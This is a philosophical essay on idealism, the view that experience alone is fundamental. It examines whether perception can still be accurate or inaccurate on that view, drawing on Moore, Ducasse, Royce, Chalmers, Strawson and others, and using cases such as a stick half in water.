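# Conscious experience as the basic stuff of reality, and what then becomes of accurate perception

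## What it means to take experience as basic, and what accurate perception means

Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental, so that stones, trees and stars depend on minds or experiences and not the other way round. Philosophers of the Yogācāra school of Indian Buddhism argued for versions of it, as did George Berkeley in eighteenth-century Ireland, and a small number of philosophers and scientists defend it today. People ordinarily suppose that a perception is accurate when it matches something that is not itself an experience. An old objection to idealism is that if everything is ultimately experience, it is hard to see what a perception would have to match, or how it could fail to match it. Whether this objection is fair depends a good deal on what it means for experience to be basic and for a perception to be accurate.

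### Experience, grounding and what is basic

An experience is any state that there is something it is like to be in. There is something it is like to see red or feel a toothache, but nothing it is like to have a certain blood type. The phrase "something it is like" is Thomas Nagel's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) uses it to define an experience's "phenomenal character" as what it is like for a subject to undergo the experience. "Consciousness" is another word for experience in this sense.

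Something is basic when nothing else explains it and it isn't made of anything else. "Fundamental" and "ontological primitive" mean the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018), one of the most influential accounts defines the basic as whatever has no ground, so this definition depends on what a ground is.

Grounding is the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The picketing is what the strike consists in on this occasion, though drivers can also strike by following every safety rule so carefully that the work slows down. The picketing doesn't cause the strike, which results from how the employer handled pay and benefits. Similarly, a bowl is brittle in virtue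 of the ionic bonds between its atoms. A ground can also be partial, as the picketing is, because it amounts to a strike only given further facts, such as that the picketers work for the company. Bliss (2020), in *Metaphysical grounding*, describes a common picture on which grounding runs in one direction only and links things into chains that end in something fundamental.

A basic thing can still have causes, because grounding is not causation. A philosopher can hold that brain activity causes pain and still count pain as basic, as long as pain does not consist in brain activity or anything else.

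The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, sorts the main views of mind and matter by what they count as fundamental. Physicalism (or materialism) is the view that physical facts ground all concrete facts, including the fact that somebody is in pain. Concrete facts exclude those of mathematics and other abstract subjects. Idealism is the view that mental facts ground all concrete facts, and for most of its present-day defenders these are facts about experience. According to dualism, matter and consciousness are both fundamental. According to panpsychism, some fundamental physical things have experience. An electron, for example, might have a very simple one.

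Panpsychism and idealism overlap. A panpsychist may think that an electron has experience and also some non-mental basic properties, perhaps its position in space and time, a view Chalmers calls impure panpsychism. A panpsychist who holds that every basic property is mental is also an idealist.

Dualists treat experience as basic, but not as the only basic thing. On their view, a tree is not an experience, so one can ask whether somebody's experience of the tree agrees with the tree itself. The same is true for panpsychists who hold that something non-mental is also basic. The charge that accurate perception becomes incoherent or trivial is strongest against idealism, which holds that experience is the only basic thing.

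### Kinds of idealism

Many people associate idealism with Berkeley's slogan *esse est percipi*, "to be is to be perceived." Chalmers calls this variety of idealism anti-realist idealism. On this view, a physical fact consists in suitable appearances to observers. For a cherry to be red is for it to appear red, or for closely related appearances to occur, such as those observers would have in good light.

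According to realist idealism, the physical world is mental in nature but exists independently of how it appears to observers like us. Physicists, for example, characterise mass by what it does: a massive body resists acceleration and attracts other bodies. They do not say what in the body produces these effects. A realist idealist can propose that it is some simple experience belonging to the particle itself. The particle would then have its mass whether or not anybody ever observed it. Chalmers admits that "realist idealism" may sound like an oxymoron, but he thinks this is only because people associate idealism with the anti-realist kind, which is the target of most of the familiar objections. People tend to arrive at anti-realist idealism through worries about scepticism and a reluctance to postulate anything beyond appearances, while those who arrive at the realist kind usually start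 from the mind–body problem and are willing to postulate a good deal.

Chalmers also divides idealism by the size of the minds that ground everything else. Micro-idealists put the basic experiences in the smallest physical things, such as quarks and photons. Leibniz comes close, since he grounded everything in the mental states of "monads", though his monads may have included larger things too. Chalmers knows of no living philosopher fully committed to micro-idealism, and Luke Roelofs is the nearest he can find. Macro-idealists, such as Michael Pelczar in recent work, ground everything in the minds of people and perhaps other animals. Cosmic idealists, such as Bernardo Kastrup, ground everything in one mind, which belongs to the universe as a whole or to a god.

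Mixed views are common. Berkeley, for example, takes both human minds and God's mind to be basic, which combines macro-idealism with cosmic idealism. The two divisions are also partly independent. Macro-idealists are usually anti-realists, but a cosmic idealist could also be an anti-realist by holding that the physical world consists in how things appear to the cosmic mind.

Idealism of any kind is a minority view among professional philosophers. Chalmers cites 4.3% support from the first PhilPapers Survey, conducted in 2009. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 6.63% of 1,764 respondents accepted or leaned toward idealism about the external world, including 5.44% who chose only that answer, and 79.5% accepted or leaned toward "non-skeptical realism". The 2009 and 2020 figures can't be compared directly because the 2020 survey went to a much wider group of philosophers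 and counted answers differently. Among comparable departments, counted in the same way, idealism's share was 4.3% in 2009 and 4.0% in 2020.

The survey question also left no obvious option for someone who is both an idealist and a realist, because respondents had to choose among idealism, scepticism and non-sceptical realism. Chalmers, who ran the survey with David Bourget, accepts the blame for this, though he doubts that a better question would have raised the figure for idealism much. On a separate 2020 question about consciousness, about 22% of respondents favoured dualism and 7.6% favoured panpsychism. The view that experience is basic therefore has many more supporters than the view that only experience is basic.

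### Accuracy, illusion and hallucination

Perception is accurate, or "veridical" as philosophers usually say, when things are as they perceptually seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) distinguishes three situations in which a person could have an experience as of something red. The person may be seeing a red thing, in which case the perception is veridical. The thing may be green and merely look red, which is an illusion. Or the person may have the experience without seeing anything, which is a hallucination.

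A common example of illusion is a straight stick half in water. It looks bent to someone on the bank but feels straight to someone who runs a hand along it. An illusion can involve an error about almost any feature of an object, including its location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a person who looks into a mirror without realizing it and seems to see a red fish in front of them. The fish is real and it is red, but it is behind them.

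Philosophers use "hallucination" to mean an experience that its subject could not tell by introspection from really seeing something, such as a churchyard covered in snow, when no churchyard is there. The hallucinations that drugs and illness produce do not match real seeing this closely. Most philosophers grant that an experience of the kind they define is possible, though a few do not.

The *Problem of Perception* entry defines a veridical experience as one in which somebody perceives an "ordinary object" that appears as it is, where ordinary objects are things whose existence does not depend on experience. Taken strictly, this definition implies that no experience is veridical if idealism is true, since idealists hold that there are no such objects. Idealists can accept the looser definition, on which things are as they seem, because it leaves open what a thing's being a certain way consists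 in. But it is then an open question whether their theory allows for a difference between how things seem and how they are.

### Three models of accuracy

Philosophers of perception disagree about what sort of relation accuracy is. On one model, an experience is true or false in roughly the way a report is. The *Contents of Perception* entry distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey and can be right or wrong. On this model, experiences have contents of the newspaper sort, and these are *accuracy conditions*, the conditions that must hold for the experience to be accurate. If a fish looks blue, the experience is accurate only if the fish is blue. In the stick case, the visual experience is inaccurate because its content is that the stick is bent, and the stick is not bent.

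This is a stronger claim than that the senses can mislead. A car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that the neighbour is home, but the car is not inaccurate. Defenders of the model reply that we seem able to judge experiences themselves right or wrong, as we judge beliefs. Others think all the error lies in what we make of an experience. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of experience is a raw feel, and that only the accompanying judgement is about how things are. Charles Travis, a contemporary philosopher, imagines someone who sees Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and takes them to be having an affair. On Travis's view, the person saw two people touching hands, and any mistake lies in how the person took it.

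Another model explains accuracy as resemblance. It fits naturally with the theory of *sense-data*, the objects that a person is supposed to be directly aware of in having an experience. The theory rests on what Howard Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle, the principle that if something appears to a person to have a certain quality, the person is aware of something that really has that quality. C. D. Broad argued for it using the example of a round penny that looks elliptical. He thought it hard to understand why the penny should look elliptical rather than some other shape if nothing elliptical is before the mind. On this theory, the sense-datum is therefore elliptical, although the penny is round. An experience is then accurate to the extent that the outer object has the qualities of the sense-datum. With the half-submerged stick, the sense-datum is bent but the stick is not. In a hallucination,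 there is a sense-datum but no outer object for it to resemble.

Resemblance need not be complete. A street plan is flat and made of paper, but its lines are arranged roughly as the streets are. One could require only this kind of *structural match* for an experience to be accurate, so that the relations among its parts mirror the relations among things, whatever those things are like in themselves.

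On the remaining model, accurate perception is contact with the object, and strictly speaking there is nothing for the experience to match. This is *naive realism*, the view that when someone sees a tree, the tree itself is a constituent of the experience. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare such an experience to a car crashing into a wall. The car and the wall are constituents of the crash, which could not have occurred without that car. Likewise, without the oak in the park, nobody could have the very experience they have in seeing it.

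A hallucination cannot have an absent oak as a constituent. Naive realists mostly conclude that hallucinating an oak and seeing one are fundamentally different kinds of event, even if the person hallucinating cannot tell. J. L. Austin had pointed out that different kinds of thing can look exactly alike, as a bar of soap and a lemon can. Philosophers who hold that hallucinating and seeing differ in kind are called *disjunctivists*. Illusion needs a more careful account because the object is present. French and Phillips discuss a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. A driver who sees it there is in contact with the same car, and the same redness, as someone who sees it by daylight. But they are in contact with it in different ways, and this affects what their experiences are like. The same account can be given of the stick, seen through water or felt by hand.

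In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.3% of the 1,323 philosophers who answered the question about perceptual experience accepted or leaned toward representationalism, the view that proponents of the content model usually hold. For disjunctivism the figure was 15.7%, and for sense-datum theory it was 5.0%.

Naive realists are *direct realists*. They hold that physical things exist whether or not anyone perceives them, and that people perceive such things without first being aware of something else. Many who favour the content model are also direct realists. They say that an experience represents the tree without having the tree as a part and without any inner picture in between. *Indirect realists* agree that the tree exists independently, but hold that people perceive it only by being aware of sense-data, which the tree helps to cause. Someone who accepts sense-data as mental things but denies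 that anyone perceives anything beyond them is no longer a realist about the objects of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that person a phenomenalist or an idealist. Chalmers's realist idealist is harder to classify, because on that view the tree does not depend on the person looking at it, as realists require, but does depend on experience of some kind. It is unclear from these definitions whether the tree is then independent enough for either kind of realism.

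## Whether experience can be basic at all

To call experience basic is to say that nothing else grounds it. Physicists do not at present derive an electron's charge from anything deeper, but they can measure it and state the laws by which charged things attract and repel each other. Experience could likewise be basic and still have parts, degrees, and regular connections with other things. A toothache can be mild or severe, for example, and a chord sounds different from each of its notes. If being basic ruled out having structure or obeying laws, almost nothing in physics would be basic either.

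A contradiction would have to come instead from what experience is or from some well-established fact about it. An objection that doesn't show a contradiction may still show that the view has a weakness, such as a coincidence that nobody can explain. People can reasonably reject a coherent view because it has too many weaknesses.

### The case for taking experience as basic

The usual reason for taking experience as basic is that physical descriptions seem to leave it out. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red, which suggests that there are facts beyond the physical ones. A second argument uses the philosopher's zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but without any experience. If such a creature is possible, the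 physical facts do not determine whether anyone has experience. Critics of both arguments question whether what people can know or imagine shows what the world contains.

In *Realistic Monism*, Galen Strawson (2006) reaches a similar view from a different starting point, that the existence of experience is more certain than anything else. He calls experience physical, but by "physical" he means whatever kind of stuff tables, chairs and experiences all are, and he denies that physics could describe all of it. Current physics has no terms for experience, and he thinks only a revolution in physics could supply them. He assumes that everything physical consists of "ultimates", which may be particles, fields, strings or something else. Arranged as they are in a human brain, ultimates make up experience. The question is whether they could do this if nothing about them were experiential to begin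 with.

Some features arise from parts that lack them. No single water molecule is liquid, but anyone who understands how the molecules slide past each other can see why water flows. Strawson thinks that experience could not arise from the wholly non-experiential in such an intelligible way. Its emergence would be "brute", which Goff, summarising the argument in *Experiences Don't Sum*, describes as unintelligible even to God. On this argument, anyone who accepts brute emergence has no grounds for ruling out that something could emerge from nothing, or a concrete thing from an abstract one. Strawson concludes that panpsychism, or something close to it, is the only form of physicalism that fully accepts the reality of experience.

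One can resist this by denying that the emergence would be brute. Nobody can yet explain experience the way chemists explain liquidity, but that may be because neuroscience is young. The physicist Sean Carroll takes this view, on which experience is not basic. In a passage in Why Evolution Is True's *Sean M. Carroll shows that panpsychism is unlikely and unnecessary* (2021), he expects progress to come from neuroscience and a better understanding of "weak emergence", the intelligible kind.

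One could also accept brute emergence and say that laws of nature simply connect certain brain states with certain experiences. Experience would still be basic, even though pains appeared late in the history of the universe, because brain states would cause experiences without grounding them. So the argument against brute emergence matters more for whether the ultimates involve experience than for whether experience is basic.

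None of this yet supports idealism. Strawson himself accepts that there is non-experiential being, although he finds its existence less certain. An idealist needs a further reason to think that only experience is basic, and the certainty of experience can't be that reason. The neuroscientist James Cooke makes this point in a recent essay, *Consciousness is not fundamental*. He grants that people know whatever they know through consciousness. Some idealists infer that only consciousness exists, since nobody has ever encountered anything outside it. Cooke replies that this follows only if all knowledge is direct, and compares the inference to concluding that a territory is made of paper because every map of it is. I think the comparison is fair, but it only removes one argument for idealism and gives no reason to think that something else grounds experience.

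### Whether awareness needs a separate object

The best-known attempt to find an outright mistake in idealism is G. E. Moore's *The Refutation of Idealism* (1903). Moore attacks the slogan *esse est percipi* ("to be is to be perceived"), which he thinks every argument for idealism relies on. If "is experienced" is all or part of what "exists" means, the slogan only records how somebody uses a word. To be important, it has to connect two distinct things, so that whatever exists must also be experienced. Moore admits that he cannot refute this, but he sees no more reason to believe it than to believe that whatever is green must also be sweet. He suspects that idealists find it obvious only because they confuse a colour, such as yellow, with the sensation of that colour.

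To separate consciousness from its object, Moore compares a sensation of blue with a sensation of green. He calls what the two sensations have in common consciousness, and what differs between them, blue and green, their objects. The sensation of blue therefore includes consciousness as well as blue, and anyone who thinks that blue existing is the same as somebody having the sensation has confused a part with the whole. Moore thinks people miss this because consciousness is hard to notice. When they try to examine a sensation of blue, they look through the consciousness and find only the blue.

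An idealist might agree that blue and the consciousness of it are distinct, but hold that blue is a quality of the consciousness, as it can be of a glass bead. Moore replies that even if someone's awareness were blue, it would also have to be awareness *of* blue, which is a different relation from having blue as a quality. He thinks this same relation holds in every case of knowledge, and that the object would be just what it is if nobody were aware of it. He concludes that nobody has to find a way out of the circle of their own ideas. He writes, "Merely to have a sensation is already to be outside that circle." On his view, a person has the same sort of evidence for the table as for their experience of it.

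The weak point is the step from "blue is distinct from the sensation" to "blue could exist without it". C. J. Ducasse attacked it in *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (ed. Schilpp, 1942). He points out that a person can jump a ditch or jump a jump. The ditch exists whether or not anybody jumps it, but the jump exists only while someone is jumping. He suggests that blue is related to sensing as a jump is to jumping, or a waltz to dancing. "Blue" then names a way of sensing, and to sense blue is to sense "bluely". Philosophers call this the *adverbial* view. A waltz and a tango are different dances, but neither exists when nobody is dancing. Likewise, blue and green could differ, and have consciousness in common, without ever existing apart from it.

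The adverbial view shows how to describe an experience fully without mentioning any object beyond it, which anyone who takes experience as basic needs to be able to do. Ducasse did not mean it as an argument for idealism. He held that bitterness is a way of tasting, but that quinine is a thing we taste and exists whether or not anyone tastes it.

Moore replied in the same Schilpp volume that he was now "very much inclined to think that Mr. Ducasse is right" and that his own paper had been wrong. He meant cases such as the blue of an after-image, which seemed to him as unable to exist unseen as a headache is to exist unfelt. He still thought a blue tie could be blue when nobody was looking. He also denied that Ducasse had proved the point. A "cut" in cricket is a way of hitting the ball, but a person who sees a blue after-image sees a blue *patch*, and Moore did not understand how a patch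 could be a way of seeing. He also could not find a contradiction in supposing that an after-image exists unseen. Elsewhere in his reply he felt strongly drawn to the view that people directly apprehend physical surfaces. He recognised that this view was incompatible with agreeing with Ducasse, and he called himself "completely puzzled".

Even if Moore had been right in 1903, his argument would require only that the object of an awareness be distinct from that awareness. The object could still be mental, and Moore himself says that reality may be spiritual for all he knows. On realist idealism, a tree may consist of experiences that do not belong to the person looking at it, so that person's awareness has a distinct object, as Moore requires. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who identifies the tree with the sensations of the people who see it.

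Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher, made a similar demand more bluntly. In a passage reproduced in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Existence* entry, she defines consciousness as the faculty of perceiving what exists, and concludes that "a consciousness conscious of nothing but itself is a contradiction in terms." This is hard to dispute given her definition, but an experience need not be a perception of anything. A vague feeling of gloom, for example, may have no object. Rand adds that consciousness must be conscious of something before it can identify itself as consciousness. She may be right, but a gloomy feeling can occur without being identified as consciousness. Her principle also allows for a world in which each mind is conscious of other minds.

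Naive realism conflicts with the option more directly. If someone's experience of seeing an oak is partly made up of the oak, that experience is not basic. A naive realist could still be an idealist by holding that the oak ultimately consists of experience. But the basic experiences would then be the ones that make up the oak, and the experience of seeing it would depend on them.

### Complexity and dependence on the brain

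Human experience is very complicated, but a basic thing does not have to be simple. Somebody who glances across a busy street sees dozens of shapes and colours arranged in space while hearing the traffic. This seems a lot to accept without explanation, when the basic things in physics look so simple. However, Strawson mentions a rival to his own picture of many tiny ultimates, on which there is only one basic thing, perhaps spacetime, and it would have to contain all the structure in the universe.

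People have good reason to prefer theories that start from a few simple facts. Chalmers argues on this ground against idealists who take truths about possible experiences as basic. A table looks one way from one place, would look slightly different from another, and will look much the same tomorrow. Most people explain this by saying that there is one table. If each truth about how it would look is basic, there are an enormous number of basic truths, and it is a mystery why they fit together so well.

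Idealists can reduce this problem by treating other experiences as basic. They could start with the very simple experiences that particles might have, or with a single mind whose order accounts for everything else. They then have to explain how simple experiences combine into a human one, or how one mind could contain many.

Facts about the brain do not settle whether experience is basic, though they look like a more direct refutation. A general anaesthetic can end a patient's experience within a minute, and an injury to the visual areas of the brain can remove colour from a person's sight while leaving much of the rest. But something can be basic even if we can switch it off. Physicists count photons among the fundamental particles, and anyone can start or stop a supply of them with a light switch. We would expect the medical facts if experience consisted in brain activity, but we would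 also expect them if brain activity caused it.

Strawson ties experience to the brain even more closely. He accepts that experience in animals like us is "really just neurons firing", but adds that there is much more to neurons than physics and neurophysiology can record. On his view, a drug that acts on the neurons thereby acts on the experience, so anaesthesia is not a problem.

The dependence of experience on the brain is especially awkward for an idealist who holds that a brain consists in how things appear to people. Hardly anyone sees their own brain, and for most of history nobody knew what it did, yet people's experiences still depended on its condition in great detail. The idealist can consistently say that this is simply part of the order in which experiences come, so that certain blows to the head precede certain losses of sight. But this doesn't explain why experience should depend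 so closely on an organ whose existence consists in what people see, or would see, on opening the skull.

### Whether physics leaves experience any work

Carroll's main argument in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) is a dilemma for the view that reality has mental aspects at the most basic level. If these aspects changed the known laws of physics, particles in a brain would sometimes behave differently from how those laws predict. Carroll thinks that what physicists already know should make people sceptical of this. If the aspects left the laws as they are, he finds it hard to imagine how they could help to explain anything. Everything people do, including saying that they are in pain, would have the same physical explanation with or without them. Carroll is confident in the "Core Theory", the established physics of known particles and forces, but thinks nobody understands much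 about consciousness. On this view, it would be rash to revise the physics to account for consciousness.

Philip Goff, a panpsychist, thinks this misunderstands panpsychism. His *What physicists get wrong about consciousness* (2021) presents panpsychism as an interpretation of physics, not a competitor to it. Physicists describe what matter does, and panpsychists add a proposal about what matter is. Goff's *Russellian Monism* explains how this is meant to let experience have physical effects. Physics is causally closed if physical causes suffice for every physical event that has a cause. If it is closed, a dualist who puts experience outside the physical world has trouble finding anything for it to cause. The Russellian monist, whose view is named after Bertrand Russell, makes experience part of what does the causing within the physical world, so the laws of physics don't have to change.

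In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, William Simpson (2024) replies to Carroll by suggesting a different role for mental properties, which he attributes to the cosmos as a whole. In his view, the cosmos develops towards ends that it intends, and nature is lawful at all because the cosmos has these ends. This proposal, too, requires no change to the known laws.

These replies show that basic experience is compatible with known physics, and Carroll himself claims only a reason for scepticism. But they require accepting that if the experience inside an electron were different, or if something non-experiential played the same role, every measurement would come out the same and people would talk about their experiences just as they do now. A Russellian monist can say that experience does in fact produce this talk, but no experiment in physics could show that this is right.

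### Whether there is any such thing as experience

Illusionists deny that the kind of experience said to be basic exists. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) rejects "phenomenal properties", the felt qualities that experiences seem to have, without denying that people see, feel pain and have rich inner lives. He holds that introspection misrepresents brain states as having such qualities. He compares this to the way the visual system misrepresents a Gregundrum, a real object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle. Illusionism still allows some perception to be accurate. A person can be right that a postbox is red, if red is a way of reflecting light, but wrong to think that the experience of it has a reddish feel.

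Strawson finds this denial of experience the strangest thing in the history of human thought. He argues that if somebody seems to be having a rich experience of a Beethoven quartet, then they are having one, because the seeming is itself an experience. But when illusionists say that people seem to have phenomenal properties, they mean that people represent themselves as having these properties and feel strongly inclined to believe they do. The two sides disagree about whether there is any more to the seeming than that.

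Frankish admits that illusionists can so far give only vague sketches of how the illusion arises. He also discusses François Kammerer's point that people have trouble even making sense of the idea that they might merely seem to be conscious. If illusionism is true, experience in the full sense doesn't exist, so it can't be basic. The view that experience is basic would then be false, but not incoherent. Illusionism wouldn't establish physicalism either. Frankish discusses James Tartaglia, an illusionist who thinks that reality is fundamentally neither physical nor mental.

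In *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism* (2016), Amber Ross comes closer to finding an incoherence. Ross argues that if phenomenal properties are real, facts about them must hold whatever anybody believes, so people could be wrong about the experience they are having right now, however carefully they attend to it. Chalmers had described a woman, Nancy, who takes a patch in her visual field to be one uniform shade of red although its left and right halves differ slightly. Ross asks what could make it true that the halves differ. A two-toned square in front of Nancy would not settle it, since the question is about her experience. Nor would the way the patch seems to her, since it seems uniform. Ross concludes that the supposed mistake is merely stipulated.

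Frankish recounts a similar puzzle from Daniel Dennett about *change blindness*. People can fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly masks the picture between versions. The puzzle is whether the colour in their experience changed before they noticed. If it did, people are poor authorities on their own experience, but if it did not, experience starts to look like a product of their judgements.

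I think a realist about experience should accept the first answer. Ross shows that nobody could independently check whether Nancy is wrong, but there may still be a fact for her to be wrong about. The realist then has to accept that even an attentive person can be mistaken about what they are feeling. But if experience can differ from what people believe about it, then even a world made entirely of experience would not automatically match people's beliefs about it. Whether *perceptions* in such a world could also be wrong is a further question.

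### Whether calling experience basic explains anything

The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in his 2021 book *Being You* that panpsychism "doesn't really explain anything" and leads to no testable hypotheses (quoted in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?*). He calls it an easy way out of the mystery of consciousness.

A basic thing has no deeper explanation, and physicalists also have to stop explaining somewhere. But a good choice of basic things helps explain a great deal else. Physicists can leave charge unexplained because a few laws about it account for lightning, magnets and the bonds between atoms. Nobody has comparably successful laws about which experiences go with which physical conditions. Panpsychists also have to say how small experiences combine into larger ones, and Scientific American quotes Goff admitting that this is "the serious challenge"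 for their position. Idealists have to explain even more than dualists, because they treat only experience as basic and so must account for stones and stars as well as toothaches.

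## The charge that accurate perception becomes incoherent or trivial

The *target* of an experience is whatever it has to match in order to be accurate. If a tree consists of experience, as idealists think, then so does the target of anyone's perception of the tree. Critics suspect that nothing made of experience could do this job. In full, their argument might go like this:

1. An experience is accurate only if it matches its target, and inaccurate only if it fails to match it.
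2. If only experience is basic, everything concrete is experience or consists of experience.
3. The target of an experience must be (a) something non-experiential, (b) that very experience, or (c) some other experience, or something made up of other experiences.
4. If the target is something non-experiential, it does not exist, and talk of matching it or failing to match it is empty.
5. If the target is the experience itself, the experience cannot fail to match it, and accuracy is trivial.
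6. If the target is some other experience, this turns out on inspection to be a case of (a) or (b).
7. So if only experience is basic, accurate perception is either incoherent or trivial.

Step 4 is less obvious than it looks. If someone seems to see a ghost and there are no ghosts, we say that the experience is inaccurate, not that the question of its accuracy makes no sense. By the same reasoning, if perceptions had to match non-experiential things and no such things existed, all perceptions would be inaccurate. To show that the question makes no sense, a critic has to add that nobody can conceive of a non-experiential thing for an experience to match. Some idealists think this, and people sometimes infer it from Berkeley's likeness principle, that an idea can be like nothing but another idea. Either result would be bad for the idealist, because either way nobody ever perceives a tree accurately.

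Step 5 also needs a further assumption, because something can match itself without being accurate. A newspaper story agrees with itself but can still be false. If experiences have contents as stories do, accuracy becomes trivial only if an experience conveys nothing beyond how things seem to the person having it. The step is easier to justify on the resemblance model, since a bent sense-datum resembles itself perfectly.

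A standard that nothing can fail to meet may not be a standard. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who tries to give a word meaning just by attending to an inner sensation. This person cannot tell correct uses of the word from incorrect ones, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here. He was writing about words, but if his point also applies to perception, accuracy that is trivially guaranteed is empty too.

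### The charge in print

The eighth-century Indian philosopher Sankara, in *Vedanta Sutras*, comes close to the complaint in step 4. His Buddhist opponents held that only cognitions exist, and that an object inside the mind appears "like something external". Sankara asks how they can say this without implicitly accepting that there are external things. He points out that nobody says a man called Vishnumitra "appears like the son of a barren mother".

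But people can understand what it means for something to look like an object that could not exist. Frankish's Gregundrum looks like an impossible triangle, and anyone who can think of beams and corners understands this description. The Buddhists therefore need only the idea of an external thing, without an example. If "external" just means "other than this experience", they have examples too, since they accept that there are many cognitions.

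Josiah Royce (1855–1916), an American philosopher, pressed both halves of the charge, although he was an idealist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004), he argued that an unbridgeable gap would separate us from a world entirely independent of our ideas, and that such a world would be meaningless to thought. He also criticised what he called mysticism, the view that reality is whatever is immediately present to the mind. He thought this view made error impossible. The encyclopedia article *Royce, Josiah (1855–1916)* traces a version of this second point to an 1885 book: if a judgement completely defines its own object, it is hard to see how the judgement could fail to agree with it.

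Royce was writing about ideas and judgements, so applying his points to perception takes a further step. His own solution was a version of (c). Suppose someone thinks their keys are on the table when the keys are in their pocket. The thought is wrong about those keys, so it must somehow be directed at them. Royce concluded that the keys, exactly as they are, must exist in an all-knowing mind with which finite minds are connected. An obvious objection is that some other external reality could explain the error just as well. Royce had arguments against the alternatives, but an idealist can reject his conclusion and still learn from the example that a theory of error has to explain how a mind can be directed at something it gets wrong.

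In *Idealism and Illusions*, Smithson defends idealism against a related worry, which he calls the Discrepancy Objection. It holds that idealists cannot accommodate the fact that the physical world often differs from our experiences of it. He says the objection is awkward for idealists because many of them want the world to depend closely enough on experience that people could not be wrong about everything. But too close a connection would rule out error altogether.

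Neither Royce nor Smithson thinks that (c) always collapses into (a) or (b). Step 6 reconstructs what a critic would need to finish the argument.

### A stick half in water

Smithson asks whether an idealist must say that sticks become crooked whenever they are half in water. Suppose a half-submerged stick looks bent to Ann, on the bank, and feels straight to Ben, who is in the water with his eyes shut. We would ordinarily say that they perceive the same stick, and that Ben's experience of its shape is accurate while Ann's is inaccurate. We would say this even if Ann knew about refraction and wasn't fooled.

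If the target has to be a non-experiential stick, as in (a), then no target exists. Ben's experience is then no more accurate than Ann's. Either both are inaccurate, or the question of their accuracy is empty.

If each experience is its own target, as in (b), Ann's and Ben's perceptions are both perfectly accurate. They don't disagree, because there is no single thing whose shape they could disagree about.

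If the target is some other experience, as in (c), the verdict depends on which one. Choosing Ben's feeling of straightness would give the usual verdict on Ann's visual experience, but it isn't clear why touch should set the standard for sight and not the other way round. Counting experiences won't help, because the stick would look bent to a hundred people on the bank. The idealist might appeal instead to what Ann would see if she pulled the stick out, or to the experience of some much larger mind. But if the larger mind experiences the stick from every point of view, its experiences may include the bent look from the bank, which Ann's experience would match.

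### Whether another experience can be the target

An experience outside the perceiver seems as far out of reach as matter would be, but this does not make (c) collapse into (a). Ann cannot step outside her own experience to compare it with somebody else's, which limits what she can know. The trouble with a non-experiential target, however, was that it did not exist, and an experience hidden from Ann does exist. If Ben has a toothache, Ann cannot feel it, but her guess about how bad it is can still be right or wrong.

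If the target is an experience, a critic might also try to start a regress by asking whether that experience is accurate too and, if so, what its target is. Unless the series goes on forever, it seems to end either in something non-experiential or in an experience that matches only itself.

The idealist should not let the regress begin. An experience that helps make up a tree is something for perceptions to match, and it no more needs to be accurate itself than a tree does on the realist's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kant's Transcendental Idealism* describes a similar move that phenomenalist readers of Kant can make. They distinguish a person's perception from "universal experience", and can say that an illusion occurs when someone perceives an object as having a property it lacks in universal experience. If asked whether universal experience itself could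 be wrong about the object, the phenomenalist can reply either that this is impossible or that it would not be an illusion.

An experience can be real even if what it presents is not. These are easy to confuse, which is partly why it is tempting to think that (c) collapses into (b). Smithson imagines someone who seems to see a tiger in the kitchen. If this is a hallucination, the experience still occurs, and for an idealist it is as real as anything else, but it does not follow that there is a tiger. Idealists say that every physical thing consists of experience, but they need not say that every experience is part of one.

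Yetter-Chappell uses this difference in *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*. In her view, the physical world is one vast, unified structure of experiences. A hallucinated daffodil also consists of experience, but that experience belongs only to the hallucinating person's mind. Someone who felt vertigo in front of a real daffodil would not thereby be perceiving the flower accurately, because vertigo is presumably not one of the experiences that make it up.

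Being independent of all minds is also easily confused with being independent of a particular perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* defines a mind-independent thing as one that would exist whether or not any minds existed. Idealists deny that there are such things. But for Ann to be wrong about the stick's shape, that shape only has to be independent of how it looks to her. Something can depend on a mind without depending on Ann's, as Ben's toothache does.

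Chalmers considers the objection that every idealist thinks appearance makes up reality, since idealists hold that mental states make up reality, and all mental states, or at least all perceptual ones, are appearances of some sort. He replies that only anti-realist idealists tie the shape of a stick to how the stick appears. On realist idealism, experiences make up the stick because of their structure and relations to each other, and none of them has to be an appearance of a bent stick.

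Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, shows how far an idealist can go in the opposite direction from (b). In a short statement for Edge, he says that consciousness and its contents are all that exists, and that the everyday world of tables and stars is a kind of user interface whose contents probably do not resemble the conscious realm behind it. Whether or not this view is right, it doesn't make accuracy automatic. In the blog post *A Contradiction in Donald Hoffman’s (Idealist) Fitness-Beats-Truth Theorem*, Murphy (2022) takes up Hoffman's claim that an organism that sees reality as it is goes extinct, and asks, "So there is a reality after all?" Hoffman can answer that there is, and that it consists of consciousness.

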